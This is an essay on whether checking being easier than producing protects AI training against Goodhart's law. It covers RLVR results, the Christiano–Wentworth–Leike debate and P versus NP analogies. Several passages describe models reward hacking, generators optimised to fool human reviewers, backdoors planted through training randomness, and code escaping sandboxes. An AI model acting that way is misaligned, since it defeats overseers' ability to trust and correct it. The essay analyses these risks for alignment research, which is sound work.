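# Is checking easier than producing, and does that protect against Goodhart's law?

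## Goodhart's law and the proposal to answer it with checking

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal it stood for when people optimise it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Most people know the law in a shorter form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is a persistent concern in artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems to maximise a measured score. One proposed defence relies on the observation that checking a result is often much easier than producing it. Proponents argue that if a system earns reward only for results that have passed a check, the system will have little left to exploit.

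Suppose a school authority wants children to learn arithmetic. It can't measure their understanding directly, so it sets a test every June. The test works well at first, because children who understand more score higher. Then the authority ties teachers' pay to the marks. Teachers drill the types of question that come up every year and drop the topics that are never tested. One or two secretly correct pupils' answers. Most of the teachers have done nothing dishonest, but marks rise much more than the children's arithmetic improves.

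The mark in this story is a proxy, the quantity that the authority measures and rewards in place of its true goal. The generator is whoever or whatever produces the work, such as a pupil, a program or a language model. The verifier accepts, rejects or scores the work, and may be an examiner, a suite of software tests, a program that checks proofs, or another model. Optimisation pressure is how hard somebody searches, selects or trains for a high score.

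A proxy may work well under a little optimisation pressure and fail under more. OpenAI gives an example in a post on the mathematics of proxy objectives. It wanted helpful and accurate answers from its language models, but judging those takes careful human work, so it trained a second model to predict people's preferences and used that reward model's score as the proxy. The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This shifts the distribution of answers away from the original one, and the size of the shift (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats) is a gauge of the pressure. For best-of-n, it grows only with the logarithm of n. With reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats on tasks such as summarisation before the true objective began to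 fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per question to reach 10 nats.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together. They call the true goal G and the metric M, and imagine a regulator who cannot act on G directly and so accepts whatever reaches a threshold on M.

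In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus noise, M = G + noise, so selecting for a high M selects for lucky noise as well as real merit. The top mark in a large class, for example, usually belongs to a good pupil who also guessed well. Suppose merit and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread. Then a candidate who scores 4 has, on average, merit of 2 and noise of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It need not be ruinous, because in this simple model the highest scorer still has the highest expected merit.

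Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to cases where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. A wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit will mislead anyone who uses it to predict damage in the strongest storms, when the prediction matters most. Predictions can also fail with accurate instruments if someone fits a simple formula to ordinary cases and the terms it omits become large in extreme ones.

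Causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention. A planner who picks windmill sites by wind speed and then builds many windmills slows the wind that made the sites attractive.

Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with different goals. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras for the reward, though Manheim and Garrabrant call the episode "supposed". In the causal kind, the person who relies on the metric is the one who spoils it, as when a teacher alters marks that only he uses. If the school judges him by those marks, altering them is adversarial.

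The cobra story can apply to a model in training even if the model doesn't intend anything. If some wrong answers earn reward, training makes wrong answers of that kind more frequent. Gaining reward by satisfying the check while failing the intended task is usually called reward hacking.

### The defence, a sudoku and an essay

All four mechanisms depend on a difference between the proxy M and the goal G. The proposed defence is meant to remove that difference by judging and rewarding a system only on outcomes that a verifier has checked. The argument is that checking takes less work than producing, so a modest verifier can keep up with a strong generator. Checking is also supposed to be more reliable, so few wrong answers get through. The gap between M and G should then stay small even when the generator optimises hard for M.

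Sudoku is an ideal case for checking. The solver may have to try many digits and back out of repeated dead ends. The checker only has to confirm that each row, column and box holds the digits one to nine and that the grid matches the printed clues, which takes a minute or two. No false solution can pass, because a solved sudoku is by definition a grid that meets these conditions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on training language models, makes the same point about the tasks it favours. When the check is the goal, there is no gap between the two to exploit.

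An essay, though, can take longer to check than to write. In an afternoon, somebody can write several pages of confident factual claims that a careful reader would need days to check. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the essay as an example, along with a new diet, which takes seconds to propose and years to test on a population. The difference in effort between producing something and checking it is the verification asymmetry, and either task can be the harder one. Sometimes there is hardly any difference, since anyone who wants to confirm the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less has to add them again.

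Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier relative to producing. With an answer key, marking a competition problem is trivial, and with ample test cases nobody has to read a program line by line to see whether it works. But somebody must first write the key and the tests, and tests cover only the cases that their author thought of. A wrong program can pass them all and be accepted, however easy they are to run. The defence therefore depends on two separate claims, that checking takes less effort than producing and that it is reliable. Both are true of the sudoku, which makes them look like a single claim.

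### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The established way to train a chatbot on rewards was reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a learned reward model as the proxy. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly published language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for a variant that keeps most of the machinery and puts a checking function where the reward model used to be. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice tasks for such training, describes a loop that comes down to this:

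1. Draw a question for which a check exists, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer.
2. Let the model write several candidate answers.
3. Run the verifier on each one, and give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that the passing answers become more probable and the failing ones less so.
5. Go back to the first step with another question.

*Tulu 3* gave a reward of 10 rather than 1 for a correct answer, and penalized the model for drifting away from its starting version. Training used roughly 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, marked by comparing the final answer with the right one, and half were instructions with constraints that a short program could test. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the smaller of the two models tested in detail went from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the larger one stayed at 93.5%.

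*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported a much bigger effect. Its model R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. An accuracy rule compared the final result with the known one or ran the code on test cases, and a second reward encouraged the required layout. The algorithm then weighted each answer by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 pass, and the layout reward is ignored, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing answer receives a weight of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The fewer answers pass, the more weight each passing one gets. If all 16 pass, or all fail, the weights are all zero and the question contributes nothing. The update reinforces the whole of a passing answer, including its reasoning, although the accuracy rule checks only the result.

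The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 such steps. Taking the most common of its many answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score.

The DeepSeek developers took account of the problem Goodhart's law describes, though they did not name it. They did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. For the finished model, R1, they did need learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no simple rule captures. But they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that a longer run could lead to reward hacking. This is fairly good evidence that a rule-based check holds up better under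 optimization than a learned score, at least in mathematics, code and logic.

Even there, the check missed some faults. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, but the rule for scoring final answers didn't penalize either fault. For R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted a slight loss of performance. *Tulu 3* had already reported a similar problem under the heading "Overoptimization Happens." The further the developers let a model drift from its starting point while training it on the verifiable reward, the lower its average score across all evaluations tended to be.

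Some accounts of the method are more confident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits RLVR with the "absence of reward model error" and recognises one remaining failure, in which an answer passes verification without being correct. That exception is large, and it is the failure we would expect from Goodhart's law whenever a check is imperfect.

How well checking protects against Goodhart's law also depends on what counts as a verifier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the word to symbolic checks (an answer key, a compiler, a proof checker), to learned models that score answers, and to hybrids that run tests first and then use a model to judge style or safety. Learned verifiers extend the method to tasks without an exact check, but *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on training with them, warns that a single verdict on a complex request can be noisy, since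 an answer may meet some requirements and miss others. It proposes a checklist with partial credit, which means that incomplete answers also earn some credit. *What Broke & Why* notes that flattery can sway a learned scorer but not a program that runs tests. The defence is therefore stronger when the verifier is a compiler than when it is a learned model.

### An old intuition put to work

The idea that judging is easier than making is old, but for a long time it had little technical importance. RLVR changed this because, as Wei observes, the ability to verify solutions is equivalent to the ability to create a training environment. Developers can now direct an enormous amount of computation at a check that is easy to run. R1-Zero's training used 512 answers at each step and more than five million in all, far more than any panel of examiners could mark. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek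 AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who called the model "quite influential" among her colleagues in the field. Whether checks are reliable as well as easy has therefore become a practical question, because each of those five million attempts is a chance to hit on an error that the verifier accepts.

The best-known statements of the idea apply it to people judging research done by AI or to programs judging answers in training. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every domain of research and development. He saw no good reason to think that people could not verify AI contributions to alignment research. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave the greater ease of evaluation as one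 of five reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), but granted that too much optimisation would spoil any proxy for good research. In 2025 Wei applied the idea to training, proposing a "verifier's law" that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the general claim in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He argues that people overlook serious defects in most of the goods they buy and would also overlook them in research they delegated to AI.

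## The argument premise by premise

Christiano, Leike and Wentworth disagree about whether checking is easier than producing. The defence against Goodhart's law depends on that claim and on others that get less attention. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For the tasks that matter, checking a result costs less than producing it.
2. The saving can buy an accurate check.
3. The check stays accurate when somebody optimises candidates to pass it.
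4. Therefore, optimising for the check improves the true outcome.

Here, an accurate check must be right about whether the work achieves the goal, not just whether it meets the specification (the written statement of what the work must do). An examiner can mark every sum correctly, and the marks will still mislead the school authority about the topics the test leaves out.

A check protects against Goodhart's law if it stays accurate under optimisation, although most of the debate is about how much effort checking takes. An accurate check that nobody could game would give this protection even if it took as much effort as doing the work, but no developer could afford to run it on the five million answers that R1-Zero wrote in training. Reducing the effort lets people use a check more widely, but a check that a generator can fool gives no lasting protection at any scale.

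### Easier than producing, easy, and hard to fool

People often treat three different claims as one: checking is easier than producing, checking is easy, and checking stays reliable under optimisation. The example of a second-hand car shows how they differ.

Suppose a buyer wants a car with little wear. Judging a car takes less work than building one. The buyer can read the mileage in a second, and among honest sellers it is a good guide to wear. But if buyers pay more for a low reading, some sellers will wind the odometer back, and the reading will become a worse guide. A mechanic could strip down the engine and measure the parts, which is very hard to fake, but that takes days and costs more than this buyer can spend.

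Reading a car's odometer and stripping its engine are both easier than building a car. Only reading the odometer is also easy in the ordinary sense, and it stops being a reliable check once sellers optimise for it, whereas stripping the engine stays reliable. The buyer was never going to build a car, so the comparison with building one doesn't help them decide which check to use or whether either is good enough.

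The example also exposes a weakness in the idea that effort saved by not producing something can go into checking it accurately. A car buyer avoids the cost of building a factory, but never had that money to spend on inspecting the car. Similarly, people who delegate work they could not have done themselves avoid an enormous effort but gain no extra time or skill for checking. Checking may also require a different skill from producing, in which case spare effort of the wrong kind won't help.

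### Sport, smartphones and jobs

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike gives everyday evidence for the premise that checking takes less effort than producing. He argues that any sport or game worth watching has to be easy to judge, so that the audience can tell who is ahead, and hard to play well, so that the best players can stand out from almost everybody else. Spectators compare units and economies in the computer game StarCraft, material and position in chess, and the score in football, though judging a chess position well can be difficult.

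Games are a favourable sample because people design them to be watchable and write rules that settle who has won. But even games have signs of success that don't decide the winner. Leike mentions kills and gold as ways to tell who is ahead in Dota, another computer game. A team that earned a bonus for every kill would have a reason to chase kills when it should be trying to win.

His next examples are consumer products. Comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one, whether the comparison is of memory, screen or how the phone feels in the hand, which is why people read online reviews. But Leike also describes a market where buyers can't check quality well. Nutritional supplements frequently lack the benefits or the amount of active ingredient that their makers claim, and some contain unhealthy contaminants. Detecting this takes expensive laboratory equipment, so most buyers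 can only judge a supplement by how they feel after taking it. Where regulation is also weak, low-quality products often flood the market. This looks a lot like Goodhart's law, because the makers compete on what customers can judge, which is mainly the label.

The argument from employment is more indirect. An employer can't put as much effort into judging an employee as the employee puts into the job. If such limited appraisal carried no information, promotions and dismissals would be more or less random, and firms that skipped appraisal would outcompete firms that didn't. If Leike's argument works, it shows that appraisal carries enough information to be worth its cost to the firm. Appraisal could meet that standard and still miss a great deal, and Leike doesn't claim that companies judge their staff perfectly. He also cites figures from peer review at an AI conference, where reviewers spent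 about a hundredth of the authors' time and still often agreed with one another.

Leike himself lists exceptions, starting with cryptography. Writing your signature is easier than deciding whether a given squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he repeated these exceptions and said that what matters is whether the principle fails for the things people care about. Wei notes an exception that involves no secrecy, which is that with certain data-processing programs, following someone else's code to confirm that it works takes as long as writing the program yourself.

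*Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* gives two further caveats that bear more directly on Goodhart's law. One is that inputs built to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, Go programs that play better than any human have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In AI research, someone can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, by controlling only the random numbers used in a model's training. A reviewer who didn't know this could read the training code carefully and still miss the flaw. Leike thinks that evaluating such inputs might still be easier than generating them. Even if he is right, that doesn't ensure that a reviewer will catch the backdoor.

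The other caveat is that some checks can't use feedback from the real world. Programmers usually find out whether code works by running it. If they suspect that it contains a trojan, or that it will try to escape the sandbox that confines it, they have to review it before running it. Leike says that it could then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw, and he mentions Rice's theorem, which limits what any general procedure can determine about the behaviour of programs. So whether code is easier to check than to write can depend on whether its author is trusted.

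### A house full of hidden defects

Wentworth's objection in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* starts with things he has bought for his house, such as a keyboard, a desk and a refrigerator. If he picked one at random and researched it in depth, he expects he would usually find a defect that he had not noticed, that made his life worse, and that would have been worth paying to fix. Because customers don't notice the defect, it doesn't affect which product they buy, and the manufacturer has no incentive to fix it.

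In his replies to comments on the same post, Wentworth gives a more specific example. His neck has become sore at a desk many times because the screen was at an awkward angle. He adjusted his neck without thinking, and the pain came much later, when the cause was no longer obvious. He believes that chairs, keyboards and mice are often awkward in the same way. He also cites the faults of single-hose portable air conditioners, which he and Christiano had debated.

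These buyers could spend longer on inspection and still miss the defect, because they don't know what to look for. Wentworth expects that people who delegate alignment research to AI would likewise receive work that was bad in ways they didn't think to check. He attributes to Christiano the view that verification is generally easy, and gives it roughly zero probability. He still sees a significant chance that people will succeed in outsourcing most alignment work, though he doesn't expect outsourcing to usually work.

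Several commenters answered that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim. One wrote that Christiano claims verification is easier than generation, whereas the post is about whether verification is easy. Overlooked faults in a refrigerator would count against Christiano's claim only if creating a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing the faults. Another commenter found it easier to confirm that a chair was comfortable than to make one. A third questioned the observation about overlooked faults, reporting that research into popular products mostly turned up good features that had not been apparent before.

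The critics are right that checking is easier than producing. Someone who buys a refrigerator is far better off than someone who has to build one, even if the refrigerator has hidden defects, and that is enough to make delegation worthwhile in most of ordinary life. But a defence against Goodhart's law also requires the check to be accurate. Wentworth's examples count against that premise, though not against the first, because his buyers avoided nearly all the labour of manufacture and still had no accurate check of what they bought.

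Wentworth accepts that every product has some properties that are easy to verify, and that it is usually easy to get someone else to supply those. But he argues that they seldom include everything that matters. If an AI system could kill people, he argues, one hard-to-verify property that people need to survive is enough to prevent them from outsourcing its alignment.

The damage done by an unchecked property depends on what the generator gains by neglecting it. A chair maker who ignores your neck is indifferent to it, so harder competition over price and looks may leave the chair about as uncomfortable as it was. But a supplement maker saves money by leaving out the active ingredient, and harder competition gives them a reason to put in less. Wentworth's household goods are mostly like the chair, so they are good evidence that buyers overlook things but weaker evidence about what happens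 as optimisation pressure rises. He acknowledges that his claim would also take a lot of work to test, because it makes weak predictions about many products and each would need a thorough investigation. For now, both sides are arguing largely from personal experience.

### Evaluation when Goodhart is the main problem

Wentworth and Christiano had already argued about optimisation directly, in response to Leike's post *Alignment MVP*. The post proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment: people would build an AI system just good enough to help them find better solutions, rather than try to solve the whole problem at once. In the discussion of the proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth objected that optimising for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. He wrote that evaluation "is not actually easier than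 generation, when Goodhart is the main problem".

Christiano replied that it was very unclear how big a problem Goodhart's law was for alignment research, because that depends on the technical domain. In mathematics, it is much easier to recognise a good result than to find one, and he saw similarly massive gaps in physics and computer science, even without formal theorem statements. In other domains, everything rests on complicated judgements, and evaluating work is not much easier than producing it. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle. He also suspected that two different problems were being confused. People usually worry that a system will find it easier to hijack its reward signal than to perform a hard task, and he didn't think this had much to do with how easily people can evaluate research.

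Wentworth thought evaluation is easier in some domains than in others because their main concepts have more robust formulations, which he calls "True Names". Mathematics, physics and computer science have very robust ones. Even within physics, he said, evaluation isn't easy where nobody has a robust mathematical formulation of the phenomenon. Alignment researchers don't yet have such formulations for the things they study, and he sees finding them as the purpose of foundational research on agency.

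Christiano disagreed with this account. He answered that robust formulations are themselves much easier to recognise than to generate, and that "recognition is not trivial" is a different claim from "recognition is as hard as generation". The history of mathematics gives him some support. Mathematicians worked with continuous curves for well over a century before they had an exact definition of continuity, but a student today can test the definition on awkward examples in an afternoon and see why it is a good one.

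Christiano and Wentworth can both be right, because Christiano is defending the premise that checking is easier than producing, while Wentworth is questioning whether the check stays reliable under optimisation. A program can apply an exact definition to millions of candidates, including strange ones, but experts still have to judge informally whether to adopt that definition. They can do this much faster than they could have invented the definition, but a generator rewarded for persuading them can try to sway that judgement as it would any other.

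Wentworth argued that of all the possible ten-page documents a human evaluator would accept as good alignment proposals, only a tiny fraction would be correct. Correctness is a complicated extra condition, and in so large a space such a condition shrinks the number of candidates exponentially. Another participant in the discussion gave illustrative numbers. Among all strings of 10,000 bits, perhaps 2²⁰⁰ are proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A promising-looking proposal drawn at random would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct, and selecting harder for a promising appearance would not improve the odds.

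More time to think would help, though perhaps not enough. The participant guessed that 2³⁰⁰ proposals would be persuasive in a training loop, 2²⁵⁰ after Christiano had thought for a day, 2²⁰⁰ after a month and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years. If all the correct proposals are still among the persuasive ones, these figures imply that five years of expert attention would leave one correct proposal for every million billion persuasive ones. The numbers are invented, and no generator draws at random from all the persuasive proposals. The same participant pointed out that researchers who sincerely look for the truth explore only a tiny part of this space, and that most of what they find there is correct. The proportion of correct proposals therefore depends on how the generator searches, and training changes how it searches.

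Christiano replied that the counting argument applied equally to a human author, and that thinking about delegating to sociopathic humans would be more informative. He conceded that fooling the evaluator is obviously easier than doing good work when evaluations are short. When they are long and well-informed critics point out holes, he thought doing good work rapidly becomes easier, though this depends on the kind of work. Wentworth answered that human authors can inspect the reasoning that led to their own proposals, so they can trust the process as well as the product. He added that an AI would probably think very differently from us and might find human-looking reasoning easier to fake than to follow. Christiano summarized the position he rejected as the claim that evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is "basically perfect", which seemed obviously wrong to him. Wentworth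 agreed that this was the crux, and the exchange ended there.

Participants in the same discussion also disagreed about how much work to count as part of checking. One thought that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments and gave cryptography as an example. Designing the widely used cipher AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning how to recognise a good cipher, and there is still no proof that AES is secure. Christiano had no doubt that recognising a good cipher is easier than generating one. The answer depends on whether checking includes the research through which people learned how to check. One can reasonably leave that research out for a mature subject, because earlier generations have already done it, but for a new subject such as alignment, much of it may still need to be done.

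Though generally optimistic, Leike doubted the strong claim that people will be able to tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least won't accept any bad ones. This claim depends mainly on soundness, which means never accepting a wrong answer. Rejecting some good proposals is less serious, since more computation can produce more candidates. In a reply, he said the strong claim was unlikely to be true, though he wasn't certain that it would fail for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. He was more optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance would be better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

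He also argued that if evaluation were no easier than generation, human researchers would be in trouble too, because they couldn't convince others that a good proposal was worth adopting. One reply was that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to have been selected for looking secure while being insecure. We rely partly on colleagues' good faith when we accept their work, so a long record of successful human collaboration provides less evidence than it seems to about work that a system has optimised for approval.

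A later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, takes a position between the two by dividing up the field. It is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate with experiments and formal methods, and proposes using that research to help automate the more conceptual kind. This fits both Christiano's estimate that alignment lies in the middle and Wentworth's view that how easy work is to evaluate depends on what a field can check it against.

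### What outcome checking does to the four mechanisms

The four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe put different demands on a check, so the defence works better against some than against others.

Outcome checking reduces regressional Goodhart, in which selection favours candidates whose scores were raised by luck. In the simple model where a score of 4 meant an expected merit of only 2, averaging nine independent checks of each candidate cuts the spread of the noise to a third, and a candidate who averages 4 has an expected merit of 3.6. Easier checking therefore improves accuracy here by allowing more checks. The checks have to err independently, though, because nine examiners who all overlook the same mistake are no better at catching it than one. An exact check, such as testing a sudoku solution against the rules, has no noise and removes the effect.

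With extremal Goodhart, the result depends on how the verifier works. A check that applies the definition of the goal removes the problem, since the rules of sudoku apply to a bizarre grid as well as an ordinary one. A test suite reduces the problem for the cases its author covered. A learned judge may do little about it, because training can push the generator towards answers unlike those the judge learned from. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), called the reward model in ordinary chatbot training "just a vibe check" for the kinds of answer that human raters seem to like. He added that developers can't train against it for too long, because the model quickly learns to game it.

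The timing of a check matters most for causal Goodhart. The planner who chose windmill sites by wind speed would avoid the error by measuring how much electricity the windmills generate once they are all running, because that measurement includes the effect of building them. Checking the plan beforehand would not avoid the error, however accurate the check is about wind speeds before construction. A trial with one windmill may not avoid it either, since the harm comes from building many.

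The ease of checking helps least against adversarial Goodhart. If a check of the true goal is sound, a hostile generator can't get a wrong answer accepted unless it can tamper with the check or the record of its result. With any weaker check, the generator can concentrate on the errors the check misses. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes a public competition whose organisers had to redesign their measure of safety for the following year. In what the essay calls a cat-and-mouse game, they tried to find exploits in the measure before contestants could use them to raise their scores without building safer tools. They had to do this work even though the measure was ready to run. The essay's first principle is to assume that every evaluation is adversarial.

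## What the comparison with NP problems supports

The claim that checking is easier than producing resembles a conjecture in computer science, that P is not equal to NP. The resemblance gives the defence against Goodhart's law some mathematical authority, but only part of it is deserved. The conjecture concerns formal problems with exact answers, and a perfectly reliable check is part of the definition of those problems.

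### Sixty numbers and a target

Suppose you have 60 whole numbers, each about twenty digits long, and want to know whether any selection of them adds up to a certain target. Computer scientists call this the subset-sum problem. Each number can be in or out, so there are 2⁶⁰ possible selections, or about 10¹⁸. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would take more than 36 years to try them all. But if a friend tells you which numbers to use, you can check her answer with at most 59 additions, which you could do by hand in an hour or two.

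Your friend's list is a certificate, which is extra information supplied with an answer that lets a verifier confirm it quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has such a certificate. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve quickly without one. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length 60, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 3,600, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10¹⁸.

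Stephen Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, gives the exact definition. A problem L is in NP if there is a number k and a polynomial-time check R such that, for every input w:

w ∈ L ⟺ there is some y, with |y| ≤ |w|ᵏ, for which R(w, y) holds.

Here w is the question (the 60 numbers and the target), y is the proposed certificate, and "w ∈ L" means the true answer is yes. The bars mean length, so the condition on |y| keeps certificates short enough to read.

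The left-to-right direction of the double arrow is completeness, which means that whenever the true answer is yes, some certificate exists that the verifier will accept. The right-to-left direction is soundness, which means that if the verifier accepts at least one certificate, the true answer is yes.

Soundness in this sense covers every string that anybody could submit. No string can fool the check, so it doesn't matter whether y came from a friend or from a program that spent years searching for a way to fool it. For problems in NP, the definition therefore guarantees two premises of the defence against Goodhart's law, that the check is accurate and that it stays accurate when somebody optimises candidates to pass it. The definition doesn't settle whether producing is harder than checking.

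### What P ≠ NP would add

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier that can solve the problem alone can ignore the certificate. Nobody knows whether NP contains anything more. Its hardest members are the NP-complete problems, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Subset-sum is NP-complete. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, gives another example, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but anyone who has the right 300 names can confirm them by looking up 44,850 pairs. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of this problem, or of any of the tens of thousands of problems equivalent to it.

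Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026, despite a series of AI-generated results on related problems. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis is that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of simple conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) claims a method whose number of steps is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. The two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis, and a third who had long doubted it, are helping to organise an independent review, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

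Even a correct algorithm of this sort would not settle P versus NP. A running time of 2 to the power √n would refute the hypothesis, but would still mean about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables. The result would, however, make the gap between producing and checking narrower than many researchers had assumed. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that AI-generated proofs of an algebraic analogue of the conjecture raised it to 96%. He thinks a proof of P ≠ NP might follow soon, whereas Computational Complexity advises readers not to expect one soon.

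Mathematicians have proved only a small part of what they believe about how hard producing is. One way to prove P ≠ NP would be to show that some problem in NP needs circuits (networks of logic gates) whose size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the known lower bounds for general circuits on such problems had been only linear. Two researchers then noticed a bound that grows slightly faster than the input length in a long OpenAI preprint, but specialists had not yet confirmed it.

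A proof of P ≠ NP would also concern only worst cases, and an NP-complete problem can have many easy instances. The subset-sum problem above can be solved without trying all 10¹⁸ selections. A program can split the 60 numbers into two groups of 30, list the roughly one billion sums that each group can make, and look for one sum from each list that together equal the target. A well-equipped computer can do that in minutes. If all the numbers are below 1,000, the task is easier still, because no total can exceed 60,000 and a program can mark off which totals are reachable.

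Stephen Cook notes that even if P ≠ NP, every problem in NP might still have a fast algorithm that works on "most" inputs. That could make cryptography impossible, since a code is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to find. Cryptographers rely on a stronger assumption, that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given only the output for a randomly chosen input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large random primes is a leading candidate. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, John D. Cook writes that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that they exist.

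Protection against Goodhart's law doesn't depend on NP problems being hard to solve. If somebody found a fast practical algorithm for every problem in NP, solving subset-sum would become easy, but 59 additions would still expose every false answer. Stephen Cook writes that a computer could then also find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. He adds that it could design aircraft wings or compose music, to the extent that somebody could write an efficient program to recognise a good wing or a good tune. With an optimiser that strong, the quality of the wings and tunes would be limited by how accurately that program recognised good ones.

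### A program that halts

Wentworth objects to the analogy because NP is, by definition, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P ≠ NP, some of these problems are harder to solve than to check. But that wouldn't show that solutions to other kinds of problems are easy to check, or how many of the tasks people care about are in NP.

His counterexample uses the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually finishes instead of running for ever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that applied it to the program's own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted, looping for ever if the prediction was "halts" and stopping if it was "runs for ever". The procedure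 would therefore be wrong about that program.

One commenter replied that a customer who wants a program that halts doesn't have to judge every possible program. If someone sends in a program that searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and stops when it finds one, the customer can send it back and ask for something simpler. A program with no loops and no calls to itself always halts, so a verifier that accepts only such programs never accepts one that runs forever. This verifier is sound but not complete, because it rejects many programs that do halt. Similarly, many websites make their users write in a more restricted notation than HTML, the code that web pages use, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of HTML is harmless.

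Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for cases that fool the customer as well as the verifier. Sending work back helps only when the customer has doubts, and the dangerous programs are the ones the customer confidently misjudges. This is a good answer when a person decides what to reject by their own sense of what is obvious. It is much weaker against a written rule such as "no loops", which applies equally to a program designed to look innocent.

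Others replied that the generator should supply a proof along with the program. In the definition of NP, the verifier receives a certificate for the answer, whereas Wentworth's verifier receives only a program. A program that halts has a certificate, the number of steps it takes, and anyone can check this by running the program for that many steps. Cook points out that the halting problem has a checking relation much like those in NP, but without the limit on the certificate's length. That limit matters in practice because a short program can run for longer than the age of the universe before it stops. The customer can still refuse any proof that takes too long to check, but will then reject more programs that do halt.

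Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought the complexity-theory version of the claim deserved more credit. P and NP are classes of problems, and a problem can have many different proof systems, meaning rules for what counts as a certificate and how to check it. Wentworth had fixed one way of checking. Kosoy fixed a decision problem instead, left the proof system open, and argued as follows:

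1. Take any sound and complete proof system for the problem, and any algorithm that finds a proof when there is one and otherwise reports that there is none.
2. Define a new proof system in which every certificate is blank.
3. To check a blank certificate, run the algorithm from the first step and accept if it finds a proof.

The new system is sound and complete because the old one was, and checking in it takes no more effort than producing a proof in the old one. So for a fixed decision problem, if we can choose the proof system, checking is never harder than producing.

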